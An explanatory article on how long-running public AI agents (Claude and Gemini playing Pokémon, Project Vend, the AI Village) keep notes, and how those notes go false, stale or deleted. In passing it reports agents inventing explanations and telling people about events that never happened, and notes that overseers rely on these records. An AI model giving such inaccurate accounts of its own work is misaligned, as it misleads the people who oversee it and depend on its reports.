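# Note-keeping failures in long-running public AI agent experiments: Claude Plays Pokémon, Project Vend and the AI Village

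## How long-running agents keep notes, and the ways the notes can fail

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Since early 2025, several such agents have worked in public for weeks or months. In Claude Plays Pokémon, David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic has its Claude models play the Game Boy game Pokémon Red on a livestream. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, an independent engineer, Joel Zhang, had Google's Gemini play the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025, agents from several companies share a group chat, each have their own computer, and pursue goals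 such as organising an event or selling merchandise.

All of these agents depend on notes, which are text they write for their own later use. Developers call these notes a knowledge base, a memory file, a scratchpad or a goal list. Some notes were false or out of date, and the agents ignored or deleted others that were sound. Agents went in circles, or told people about things that had never happened. These episodes raise the question of whether an agent's notes accurately record what it saw, did and thought. People who oversee an agent may read its notes to learn what it has been doing, and the agent itself often has little other information about its earlier work.

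### Why an agent needs notes

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The window has to hold the instructions, the recent actions and their results, and anything the agent needs to know about the past. Weeks of work on a task do not change the underlying model, so an agent starts a new session with only what the model learned in training and the text passed on from the last session.

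The context window fills quickly. Three days into the public stream, Claude had taken 16,884 actions, which meant roughly 16,000 screenshots. Hershey explained in a podcast interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), that this is too much to fit, so the system needs a way to condense or discard old information. Anthropic said it equipped its shopkeeper with notes for the same reason, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context window.

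What happens to the overflow depends on the harness (often called a scaffold), the software around the model that provides its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A harness can drop the oldest turns. According to OpenAI's guidance for developers, this keeps recent work word for word, but an early promise or constraint is lost abruptly when the turn containing it is dropped. The model can instead summarise the old turns, which keeps a trace of distant events but risks what OpenAI calls "summary drift", the errors introduced as facts are repeatedly reworded.

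Andon Labs had already tried dropping older history in a simulated shop, the forerunner of Project Vend. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one) and some storage tools to make up for the loss. Every model had runs that failed. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some got stuck in "meltdown" loops. Yet the failures did not clearly correlate with when the context window filled up, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits were not the cause, which suggests that an agent can be badly wrong about its situation even when no note has misled it.

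### Four designs

The developers of the two Pokémon projects built their harnesses independently. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, a comparison from April 2025, warned that the two models saw different information and had different tools, so their progress could not show which played better. For the same reason, comparing their notes cannot show which model is better at keeping them.

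Claude's harness, as first built, gave it three tools: one to press buttons, one to move the character to a chosen spot on the visible screen, and one to edit the knowledge base. The knowledge base was a set of text sections on whatever Claude thought worth keeping. Hershey's example of a possible entry was that electric attacks work well against water creatures. After each button press, Claude received a screenshot and a few facts that the harness read directly from the game, such as the current location. Every 30 actions, Claude summarised what it had just done. A summary that carried everything forward would keep growing, so the knowledge base held what had to last longer. Claude could add or edit sections at will, and it never had to look anything up because the harness placed the knowledge base in its prompt. A viewer's essay, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, also mentions a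 "critic" instance of Claude that helped with the upkeep. Hershey was not sure that this was the best arrangement, and a system of short-term and long-term text files replaced it after the second run.

Gemini had no notebook at first. In June 2025 the developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), still listed letting Gemini write down important things as a tentative idea. Gemini relied instead on summaries and goals. Roughly every 100 turns the harness replaced past messages with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the accumulated summaries again, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Later in the run, Gemini could therefore see an event from the first hours of play only as a summary of a summary. Gemini also set itself a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, as well as goals for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and the make-up of its team.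 Both the goals and the summaries were in its context, so it didn't need to look them up.

Two other parts of Zhang's harness affected the reliability of this record. The first was Guidance Gemini, another instance of the model, which read the same context every 25 turns, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the game. It also drew on its training data to suggest what to do next, but the developer warned that these suggestions were often incorrect or incomplete, so it could add errors to the record as well as remove them. The second part, the map, was safer because the harness itself recorded each tile, its type and the number of visits as Gemini explored, so the model's guesses could not enter it.

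The Project Vend shopkeeper, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, had tools for storing information "to be checked later", such as the shop's balances and projected cash flow. Claudius wrote these notes, and Anthropic's wording implies that it also had to decide when to consult them. More is known about the tools in the simulated shop, where agents had a scratchpad for free text, a key-value store, which files each fact under a label, and a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. An agent could read, write and delete notes in all three, but once a note had left the context window, the agent had to retrieve it to see it again. Anthropic later counted learning and memory among the substantial challenges of Project Vend's first phase, and suggested that a database of dealings with each customer would help.

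In the AI Village, an agent works in sessions of about 40 actions, such as clicks, commands or chat messages. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (June 2026), at the end of a session the harness encourages the agent to call a "consolidate" tool, which prompts it to write down everything it wants to remember from its current context. The harness adds this entry to the end of the agent's existing memory and starts a new session with the updated memory in the prompt. Consolidation, the step at which an agent records or condenses recent history before starting a new session, therefore mostly adds to memory in the AI Village, and older entries keep their original wording.

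Each agent in the AI Village writes its own memory, which persists from one goal to the next. When the memory outgrows its maximum length, the agent must shorten it, but the organisers reject drastic cuts. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes an agent that tried to halve its memory in May 2026 and ran into a minimum of 7,500 characters. To recover something it left out, an agent can use a search tool to ask a question about a range of dates, and another AI answers after seeing the full chat transcript for that period. However, the agent will only ask if it realises that something is missing. Binksmith concedes that agents do forget important things, and that occasionally one stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

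### How a guess becomes an instruction

An invented example shows what repeated summaries can do. An agent exploring a cave in a game has tried the east and north walls when it notices a dark strip at the bottom of the screen. It writes in its reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, "Dark strip at the bottom edge. Perhaps the exit is south. I haven't tried it yet."

The session ends soon afterwards, and the agent condenses its recent actions into a line or two: "Explored cave. East and north blocked. Exit probably south." This summary leaves out the dark strip and the agent's admission that it never went to look. Later, the agent has to shorten the summary again. Working only from the earlier summary, it writes, "To leave the cave, go south."

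Each step is honest and looks like sensible tidying, but an agent that reads the final line cannot tell whether it is based on walking through the exit or on seeing a shadow. If the agent goes south and hits a wall, it has more reason to doubt its own navigation than to doubt the note, so it may well try the same wall again.

Something close to this happens in the AI Village. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents often catch such errors within a session, because they can go back to their action logs. But after enough summaries only the conclusion survives, and the agent takes it as given in the next session. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". These are field observations without counts, so they show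 that the loss occurs but not how often.

### Ways a note can fail

A false entry is a note that was untrue when the agent wrote it. For example, "To leave the cave, go south" is a false entry if the exit is to the north.

An invented detail is a false entry, or a false statement to someone else, about a person, event, number or object, with no basis in anything the agent observed. An agent that recorded advice from a guide it had never met would be inventing a detail. The guess about the cave was different because it began with a dark strip on the screen. Kozobarich describes one way agents come to invent details, in which an agent finds a gap in its history, makes up a plausible explanation, and from then on treats it as fact. In a group, other agents can pick up the explanation and base decisions on it.

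A stale entry was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. "The team is badly hurt" becomes stale as soon as the team has healed. A stale entry looks the same as one that was false from the start, and a reader needs the logs to tell them apart. The agent can prevent false entries by checking more carefully when it writes them, but to deal with stale ones it needs to date its notes and update them regularly.

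Agents can also ignore good notes, especially if they have to retrieve them. In the simulated shop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long daily summary of sales and stock, with a remark on whether the day had gone well, and never retrieved any of it. Backlund and Petersson allow that the writing may still have helped it reason. Agents can also fail to follow notes that are included in every prompt. When the Village organisers asked their agents to improve their memories, AI Digest quotes Claude Opus 4.7 as saying that "rules in memory don't run themselves". It reported that it had sent a colleague the same feedback twice, although its memory held a rule about checking for its own earlier messages.

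Finally, an agent can delete a note it still needs, or leave it out when rewriting its notes. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes a run in which Claude erased all its route notes for Mt. Moon, a cave maze, because it had wrongly concluded that it was already through. A deletion is harder to spot afterwards than a false entry because someone has to compare older copies of the notes to see that anything is missing.

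### What "faithful" can mean

The word "faithful" can refer to any of four properties of a set of notes. Evidence for one property is often not evidence for the others, so each needs its own name.

Accuracy is whether a note matches the world. The way to check "the exit is south" is to look at the cave.

Fidelity to the record means that a note matches what the agent observed and did, as shown in its logs. Checking this requires screenshots, button presses and messages. Outsiders can sometimes do it themselves; AI Digest, for example, has opened more than a year of Village transcripts to researchers. A note can be accurate without being faithful. If an agent writes "Exit confirmed to the south" but never went there, the note is unfaithful even if the exit is to the south. A stale note is faithful but inaccurate, because the world has changed since the agent recorded what it saw.

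A note has influence if it changes what the agent does next. This doesn't depend on whether the note is true, since an agent can follow a false note for days and never read an accurate one. Influence is also easy to overestimate, because an agent that reads "go south" and walks south may have seen the dark strip again and reached the same idea independently. A strict test would replay the situation with and without the note. A public run happens only once, so observers usually have to infer influence from the order of events and any mention of the note in the agent's written reasoning.

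A note is sincere if the agent believed it when writing it. The agent in the cave may have been sincere throughout, even though its last summary was unfaithful to the record. An agent that wrote "north wall checked" when it knew it had skipped that wall would be insincere, even if the wall later proved to be solid. Sincerity is the hardest of these properties to establish, because logs show what information an agent had but not what it believed. The most direct evidence is usually the agent's written reasoning from the same moment. If the reasoning contains "I have not checked this" and the note reads "checked", the mismatch is strong evidence against sincerity. A match is weaker evidence for sincerity, because the model also generates the reasoning, which can leave things out.

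## Claude Plays Pokémon in early 2025: false entries and loops

Claude Plays Pokémon went public in late February 2025, the week Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hershey had started it as a side project in June 2024. His job was to help Anthropic's customers build agents, and he wanted to practise building one himself. He told MLOps Community that most standard tests give a model one prompt and grade one response, whereas it is hard to judge ten hours of an agent's work. Pokémon has visible milestones, since a player must beat eight gym leaders who each award a badge, and viewers can check whether Claude has earned one after ten hours.

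Hershey wanted to see how Claude handled a long task that nobody had prepared it for. He could have programmed a route through the game, but he said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that this would only have tested how well Claude follows instructions, which he already knew. He regarded the project as a success although Claude 3.7 Sonnet never finished the game. In launch week he had told The Information that he suspected it wouldn't finish.

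Liu's *Claude Plays Pokemon* quotes Anthropic's description of the prompt, which includes a reminder to Claude not to trust its own knowledge and to use the knowledge base. Hershey had found that what Claude remembered about Pokémon from training often did more harm than good when it was navigating. The reminder made sense for that reason, but it also encouraged Claude to believe its notes when they were wrong.

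Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) praised the new model for "questioning previous assumptions". Hershey was more modest, telling Engadget that the model spent "less time stuck on assumptions" than earlier ones, which would hold a mistaken guess forever, but that it could still spend hours acting on one.

### The runs

Accounts of the stream number its runs differently. Julian Bradshaw, in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (7 March 2025), counts a short opening attempt as the first run, though he calls it basically a test. MrCheeze, a viewer who commented on the essay, and the blogger Justis Mills leave that attempt out, so their first and second runs appear to be Bradshaw's second and third. This section calls those two the first and second full runs.

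In the first full run, Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, the cave maze on the way to Cerulean City. The run ended after 35,000 actions, with two badges. By Bradshaw's rough estimate of 40 hours per 10,000 actions, the run lasted about 140 hours, more than half of them in the cave. In Anthropic's testing, the same model had won three badges in about the same number of actions.

Bradshaw writes that this run reached Vermilion City, but also that it failed because Claude never realised it had to talk to a character called Bill. These claims are hard to reconcile because a player visits Bill before heading south to Vermilion, according to the directions in GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well*. The run more likely ended in Cerulean City, where MrCheeze places it.

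A commenter under the essay wrote that Claude spent 69 hours around Mt. Moon in the second full run, and another put it at about 68. The 78-hour figure is for the first run. Mills confirms that the two delays were separate, writing that the cave took a little over three days the first time and a little under three the second. Both figures are fairly trustworthy because viewers could read the hours from a timer on the stream. Liu also gives 78 hours, but in a passage so close to Bradshaw's that it is probably not a separate count.

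What happened after the second escape is less clear. Engadget's April article mentioned a recent reset, and one public run with this model had only three badges after more than 200,000 actions.

### The southern wall of Cerulean City

MrCheeze reported that by the end of the first full run, the knowledge base consisted "almost entirely" of falsehoods about Claude's progress in the game and how to get further. Claude became fixed on exploring the city's southern wall. Going south was reasonable because Vermilion lies that way, but Claude first had to visit Bill, who lives to the north.

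MrCheeze does not reproduce the entries, so it is unclear whether they began as misread screenshots, guesses or inventions. Liu reproduces one false entry from the same city, apparently from the same run. Claude had recorded the coordinates and blue roof of the Pokémon Center, where a player heals the team, and wrote that it was standing at the entrance, but it was outside an ordinary house. In the same section of its knowledge base, Claude had correctly recorded that it had crossed Mt. Moon and noted that it had earlier mistaken the bike shop for the Pokémon Center, but it had not marked any location as less certain than another.

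Claude corrected that entry a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened. A belief that there is a way through a long wall is harder to disprove, because failing at one spot doesn't rule out the others, and an agent that doesn't remember which spots it has tried can keep trying indefinitely. Bradshaw describes Claude walking in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken. Mills mentions other beliefs that trapped it, including the belief that the Cerulean bike shop connected different parts of the city.

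Claude never broke out of this loop. The stream's administrator said that "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to reset the game. Some viewers pointed to the meltdown loops in Vending-Bench as a precedent.

The evidence that false notes caused the failure is weak. Bradshaw and Engadget both report that Claude missed the step involving Bill, but only MrCheeze describes the state of the knowledge base. Both explanations could be true, because an agent with a false record of its progress could easily overlook a step it had not taken. But Cerulean was evidently hard for Claude even after the visit to Bill. GamesRadar describes Claude spending dozens of hours trying to leave the city at that stage of the game. It finally got through the house that leads out, then jumped down a ledge and trapped itself in the city again.

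### The deleted Mt. Moon notes

By the second full run, the new text files had replaced the knowledge base. A friend of Bradshaw's who watched the stream a lot thought the files improved Claude's navigation.

About 25 hours into Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle and all its Pokémon fainted. The game calls this blacking out, a mild penalty that returns the player to the last Pokémon Center visited. That Center was on the side of the cave where Claude had entered, but Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals, according to Mills, who saw no reason for the belief. It also deleted all its notes on routes through the cave.

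Deleting the old route notes would have made sense if Claude had really crossed the cave. Instead, Claude lost what it had written during a day of exploration, along with material that might have cast doubt on the new entry. No viewer reported that it recovered the notes or noticed the loss. The time lost to the deletion can't be separated from the effect of the false entry, because Claude was no longer trying to cross the cave.

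Bradshaw and Engadget both report the deletion, so it is better supported than the events in Cerulean. Engadget's reporter interviewed Hershey, but the article does not attribute this detail to him.

### The blackout strategy

Claude believed the cave was behind it, so it looked for an open road to Cerulean City. It settled on a path from Route 4 to Route 3, then to a northern part of Route 4 and on to the city. No such path exists, because Route 4 has two separate parts, one on each side of Mt. Moon, and the cave connects them. Claude knew from its training that Route 4 leads to Cerulean, but only the part beyond the cave does. The location the harness read from the game probably didn't help, since "Route 4" would be correct on either side.

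From then on, Claude repeated a cycle. It bumped into walls outside the cave while looking for the road, wandered into Mt. Moon, concluded that it had gone backwards, and deliberately let its whole team faint so that the game would return it to the Pokémon Center. It wrote the method down in a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", which it used in preference to all its other files. By the time Mills wrote about the strategy, Claude had used it at least eight times in a row. According to MrCheeze, Claude sometimes let its team faint while it was making substantial progress towards the real exit.

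The influence of the notes is clearer here than in Cerulean because Mills quotes Claude's written reasoning from inside the cave. Claude wrote that it had "already verified the correct path" to the city and that losing a battle was now its best option. No such path exists, so Claude was wrong about what it had done as well as about the map, and calling the path verified gave it a reason not to check.

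The strategy also seemed to work. Each time Claude blacked out, it woke at the Pokémon Center, which its notes wrongly listed as being beyond Mt. Moon, and it celebrated. Because Claude judged the result by this false entry, it could not tell that the plan had failed.

Some viewers called the deliberate losses misalignment, meaning that Claude was pursuing something other than its assigned goal. Mills disagreed and compared the behaviour to greedy hill-climbing, a search method that always takes the step that looks best immediately and so can get stuck short of the best solution. The quoted reasoning supports Mills, because it shows Claude still trying to reach Cerulean. Engadget listed the fainting among Claude's "more novel solutions", as a way to escape from Mt. Moon. Fainting did get Claude out of the cave, but always on the side where it had started.

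### The critic and the escape

According to Liu, after each summary in the original harness, the critic instance of Claude checked the knowledge base for inconsistencies, outdated information and missing details, and sent feedback to the Claude that was playing. Some form of critic remained after the memory system changed.

Mills reports that the critic at first made matters worse by strongly reinforcing Claude's belief that it had beaten Mt. Moon and should be able to go straight to Cerulean City. Later, according to a comment under the essay, the critic recognized that Claude was stuck in a loop, and Claude decided to go through the cave. Claude got out after 68 or 69 hours, more than 40 hours after the blackout that had started the trouble.

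The critic may have failed at first because it was reading the same false record. If the goal list includes "cleared Mt. Moon" and the route notes are gone, a reviewer looking for contradictions has little to find. Repetition is easier to detect, because a reviewer can see that the same plan has failed eight times even if it shares the mistaken belief behind the plan. This is only a possible explanation, since the commenter was guessing that the critic had instructions to stop loops. That comment is also the only evidence that the critic played a part in the escape. MrCheeze had put the chance of Claude questioning its belief at "basically zero", but had said it might find the exit by luck.

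A reader of Mills's post suggested a different check, which was to describe the plan to a fresh instance of Claude, with almost no other context, and ask whether it sounds good. The fresh instance would not see the false notes. The check might work less well for the Route 4 mistake, which came partly from what the model had learned in training.

Mills doubted that any extra checks would solve the problem, since they catch some errors and entrench others. He argued that Claude needed a better underlying model. He thought the new memory system had made exploration somewhat more efficient but had also made the blackout strategy possible. The second crossing was about nine hours faster than the first, but each system had only one run, so the difference could easily be chance.

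### The eastern barrier

Claude also failed to act on at least one note that was apparently right. It recorded that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern barrier, which seems to have been in Mt. Moon. Yet whenever Claude saw the eastern wall again, it tried to get through. MrCheeze is the only source for this episode and does not say how often it happened or what finally stopped it, though presumably Claude left the area.

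MrCheeze blamed Claude's temperament, because Claude never got impatient after repeated failures as a person would. Another possible cause is poor vision. Claude often entered several button presses at once and got a new picture only after the last one, so it did not see its character walk into an obstacle, as Engadget explains. It also may not have recognised the wall on the screen as the one in its notes.

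MrCheeze also noticed that Claude tended to return to places that appeared often in its notes, which is the opposite of good exploration. It once reached a ladder that it rarely found, then decided to run back and check whether another ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, led anywhere. If this tendency was real, a note saying that the eastern wall had no passage could have drawn Claude back to the wall simply by mentioning it.

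### Worse than a child?

Bradshaw thought Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. He compared the 140 hours Claude needed for three badges with the 26 hours he said an average person takes to finish the whole game. Other commenters objected that the 26-hour figure came from a website where players who have completed a game report their times. Bradshaw accepted that it was biased towards keen gamers, but remembered taking about that long himself as a child.

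The AI researcher Sam Marks replied that people get stuck in the same places. At eight or nine, he had been unable to leave the first room, because the player has to stand on the carpet and press down. An earlier model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, had never got out of the same house. Marks also quoted a player who thought the game was lost when their whole team fainted at Mt. Moon, and deleted the saved file. Claude did something very similar after its first blackout there. The Information's reporter recalled getting stuck in the same cave at eight.

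These stories show that people make mistakes like Claude's, but not that a child would have repeated them for as long. Bradshaw answered that people are much better at getting unstuck because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. Marks pointed out that a frustrated child can also ask a parent for help, which Claude could not do, but he conceded that he would have had little objection if Bradshaw had written "nine-year-old".

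Marks thought it was more useful to consider memory, vision and planning separately. He suspected that Claude's planning was not that bad, and might even match a person's, but that its memory, especially for what it had seen, was worse than a six-year-old's. If so, Claude was relying on written notes for things that even a small child can do without them, such as recognising a wall.

One commenter wished for a stream of a six-year-old playing without help, which would have been a fairer test than anyone's recollections. The argument continued in the discussion of *On Getting Unstuck*, which appeared after a later Claude model had finished the game in 2026. One reader there still judged Claude worse at this kind of problem-solving than most small children.

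## Later Claude Pokémon runs, up to the win in May 2026

Claude finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, about fifteen months after the stream began. By then Hershey had tried a series of newer models on the game, and their note-keeping had clearly improved. How much the better notes contributed to the win is uncertain.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 in *Claude 4*, claiming that it "dramatically outperforms all previous models on memory capabilities". The company's example was a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 wrote for itself while playing Pokémon with access to files. *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes some of the guide's advice, such as "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach".

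Anthropic did not say in the announcement how far Opus 4 had got in the game. When a Wired reporter asked, Hershey said it had earned three badges, the same number as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the stream, Opus 4 and the three other Claude models that Hershey tried around the same time all got stuck at the same point in the story as 3.7 Sonnet, although they reached it faster.

The claim about memory may still have been right. Hershey told viewers that Opus 4 kept track of things so much better that it noticed when it had spent 100 steps on one problem. But the stream made little use of the skill Anthropic had advertised, creating and maintaining files. The harness created a single memory file for Opus 4. Hershey considered this much better than letting the model make as many files as it liked, as 3.7 Sonnet had done, usually with bad results. Some observers thought the real obstacle was that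 the models could barely make out the game's pixelated graphics, a problem that a guide full of general advice would do little to fix.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was the first model to get past that point. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) is the fullest account of its run and the two that followed. A long-time viewer of the stream wrote it, and the viewer's friend Julian Bradshaw edited it.

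The same viewer had already described Opus 4.5's note-keeping two weeks after the model's release. Earlier models wrote a lot but rarely seemed to read what they had written, and people in the stream's chat used to guess whether Claude would look at its notes. Opus 4.5 read them routinely. Once it had written down how to get somewhere, it could return, and it got through Mt. Moon, where 3.7 Sonnet had spent days, with little trouble. The notes, including false entries, now had more influence on its play, and the viewer warned that one wrong assumption in a note could still ruin days of play.

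The run then stalled in Silph Co., an office building with many floors. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 on everything before it, where a step is one round of reasoning followed by an action. To get through, the player needs a Card Key that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless, and often failed to see them even though the harness labelled them. It searched the same floors for weeks, and when it did notice the key, it often mistook the key for an irrelevant character. It eventually picked the key up for no obvious reason.

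The building was too large for Opus 4.5's memory, but better notes might not have helped much. Opus had already searched the floor with the key without finding it, so a complete list of searched floors would have included that floor.

The Cinnabar Mansion took even longer, at 112,000 steps. The mansion has switches that open and close barriers, so a route that works now may be blocked after the next press. A note about a route is therefore useful only if it includes the switch settings. Opus 4.5 never worked out which presses affected which barriers, and it kept recording wrong conclusions in its notes. Presumably some of these entries were false from the start and others became false when Claude pressed another switch, but the viewer's account doesn't quote them, so we don't know how many were of each kind. The viewer compared Claude's eventual success to monkeys typing Shakespeare by chance.

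The Safari Zone, which viewers had dreaded, came between these two ordeals. Opus 4.5 finished it in 8,000 steps by searching methodically and keeping track of where it had been. But it left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for Strength, the ability to push boulders. Claude had mentioned the item earlier but walked past it. After the mansion, it realised it needed Strength for Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. It went back and quickly reached the teeth by following its stored notes.

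By then the notes were more than 100,000 steps old. This is the clearest success for note-keeping in any of the Claude runs, because the notes were accurate and Claude acted on them long after the original screenshots had left its context window. The task also suited written notes because the layout of the Safari Zone never changes, so a correct route stays correct, whereas almost any route through the mansion could become outdated.

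Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road but got no further. Its run ended when Claude Opus 4.6 came out two weeks later and Hershey reset the game.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the deleted switch note

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the memory folders of two Claude models after about 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had recorded what characters said, whether or not it mattered. It had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its own failures.

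One entry in that file marks a wall on a basement floor as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along a range of coordinates and gives the step number. These details let anyone who doubts the entry look up that moment in the logs or test the same stretch of wall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's similar note about its eastern barrier was hard to check. Anthropic doesn't say whether the basement wall was solid, and it chose which entries to show. The notes can't account for the whole difference in badges, since the newer model was also better at most other things.

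Opus 4.6 needed about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had too many tiles for this. Opus 4.6 began to doubt that there was a switch at all, and it stayed in Victory Road for months.

According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the model could not see the switches. A commenter who had watched the run disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 could see that one tile looked different but usually took it for an item or "floor decoration" and then ignored it. Sometimes, the commenter said, it suspected a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. The commenter also recalled that it once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the description in one of its "overzealous memory cleanups".

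The evidence for this deletion is weak. The commenter admitted to writing from memory, and nobody in the discussion quotes the note. If it happened as described, Opus 4.6 did not need a false belief to lose this note, unlike 3.7 Sonnet at Mt. Moon. A line about the look of a floor tile is easy to mistake for clutter, and the model had no other way to remember it. The commenter pointed out that a child who has got this far in the game knows what an item looks like, whereas Opus 4.6 had to work it out again each time.

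### Claude Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Hershey gave Claude Opus 4.7 two new tools, one for storing full or partial screenshots for reference and one for zooming in on a region of the screen. Opus 4.7 won in May 2026, a year after Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with more help from its harness.

The viewer who wrote the account attributes the win mainly to better vision. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without using the zoom tool. In most other respects it was only a little better than Opus 4.6, and in some it was no better.

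Another commenter reported that Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the solutions to the boulder puzzles and could quickly solve a puzzle again, which it did several times unnecessarily. In one puzzle, though, it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though its notes and screenshots correctly showed a switch to the left.

The stored screenshots helped at least once, in Cerulean City. Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center, which had "Poké" on its sign, and declared it the shop because its roof was blue. In later games in the series, shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centers have red ones, and every Claude model makes this mistake at first. When Opus 4.7 then found a building marked "Mart", it checked its screenshot and concluded that the first building was probably the Pokémon Center. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made a mistake about the same landmark, but had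 only its own written description to check. A screenshot keeps details that the model misread or left out of its notes, so the model can use it to correct a mistaken note. The viewer nonetheless doubted that the tool decided the outcome.

Luck may have played a part. Earlier models had often used the move Dig to escape from a cave when they were confused, which reset the puzzles and wasted their progress. None of Opus 4.7's Pokémon could learn Dig, and to make room in its bag it threw away the item that teaches the move. One commenter thought this was important, but the commenter who praised the puzzle notes thought Dig would only have slowed Claude down, because it could have used those notes to solve the puzzles again.

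### What changed in the harness

Hershey changed the harness from model to model, adding some kinds of help for Claude and removing others. A reader, Joshua Levine, quoted part of Hershey's list of the changes for Opus 4.5. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* and the comments under it describe most of the other changes.

| Change | In place for | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One memory file instead of many | Opus 4 | Fewer files to maintain |
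| Navigation tool handles water and avoids spinning and teleport tiles | Opus 4.5 | Mazes become easier |
| Next screenshot waits until the character stops spinning | Opus 4.5 | Claude sees where it has landed |
| Fewer prompts written for particular situations | Opus 4.5 | Less help |
| No critic instance | Opus 4.7 | Nobody else checks for loops |
| Fewer visual hints and less general advice | Opus 4.7 | Less help |
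| Looser limits on memory files and button presses | Opus 4.7 | More freedom, more room for mistakes |
| Zoom and stored screenshots | Opus 4.7 | Better access to visual detail |
| Repeated presses of the A button in menus and dialogue | Opus 4.7 | Fewer steps per battle |

The changes listed for Opus 4.7 were in place by the time of its run, though some may have been made earlier. Opus 4.7 ran without the critic, so it had to catch its own errors, but there was also no reviewer to reinforce them, as the critic had at first done at Mt. Moon.

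Because of these changes, a falling step count isn't reliable evidence of better notes. One commenter pointed out that Opus 4.7 could queue far more button presses in a single step than earlier models, and estimated that its progress was probably slower than Opus 4.6's when counted in button presses. The order of events also varied, because Opus 4.7 often left a dungeon when it ran into difficulty and did something else first. The steps between first entering a dungeon and finally leaving it therefore include unrelated work.

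Step totals are misleading even for comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, because most of the difference comes from two places. Opus 4.5 took roughly 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, and Opus 4.6 took about 30,000. But Opus 4.5 spent some 162,000 of its steps in Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion, and without them its run comes to about 37,000. In one of those places, the main problem was that it refused to pick things up.

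Rerunning the older models in the newest harness would help to separate these causes, but according to the account of the win, the game is too long and expensive for that. Each model has only one run documented in this much detail, and the models also differ in how much knowledge of the game they have from training.

Other tests show how much a harness can affect results. *Continual Harness* (2026) describes an agent that starts Pokémon with a bare interface and rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory as it plays. *Continual Harness* reports that, across several leading models, this agent needed substantially fewer button presses than one with a minimal harness, and recovered most of the advantage of a harness that experts had built by hand. Because the prompt and skills changed along with the memory, this result doesn't isolate the effect of notes either.

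Giving one model the same task with and without a place to write notes tests note-keeping more directly. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for hard-to-find information. A memory folder raised the model's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%, a modest gain on a task much shorter than a Pokémon game.

### Claude Fable 5 and Pokémon FireRed

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that a new model, Claude Fable 5, had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red. The model received only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or information read from the game's memory. Anthropic called the harness "minimal" and "vision-only", but did not say whether Fable 5 kept notes, summarised its history or both. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes no section on Pokémon.

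The announcement does report how notes affected play in another game, the deck-builder Slay the Spire. Memory files that persisted between sessions improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This is better evidence about notes than the FireRed win, because it compares play with and without the files.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the independent blogger qingze argued that Fable 5 must have had some kind of memory, since no context window could hold the whole game. qingze built a harness to test this and used it to run a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. Every 20 turns, the model replaced its history with a summary. It also had a page of notes that it could rewrite at any time and that the harness showed it every turn. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns.

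One line of the prompt told the model to treat its notes as "past guesses, not ground truth". qingze had added it after a small model in an earlier run wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and then trusted this entry over the screen for more than 1,800 turns. Hershey's original prompt had instead encouraged the model to trust its notes.

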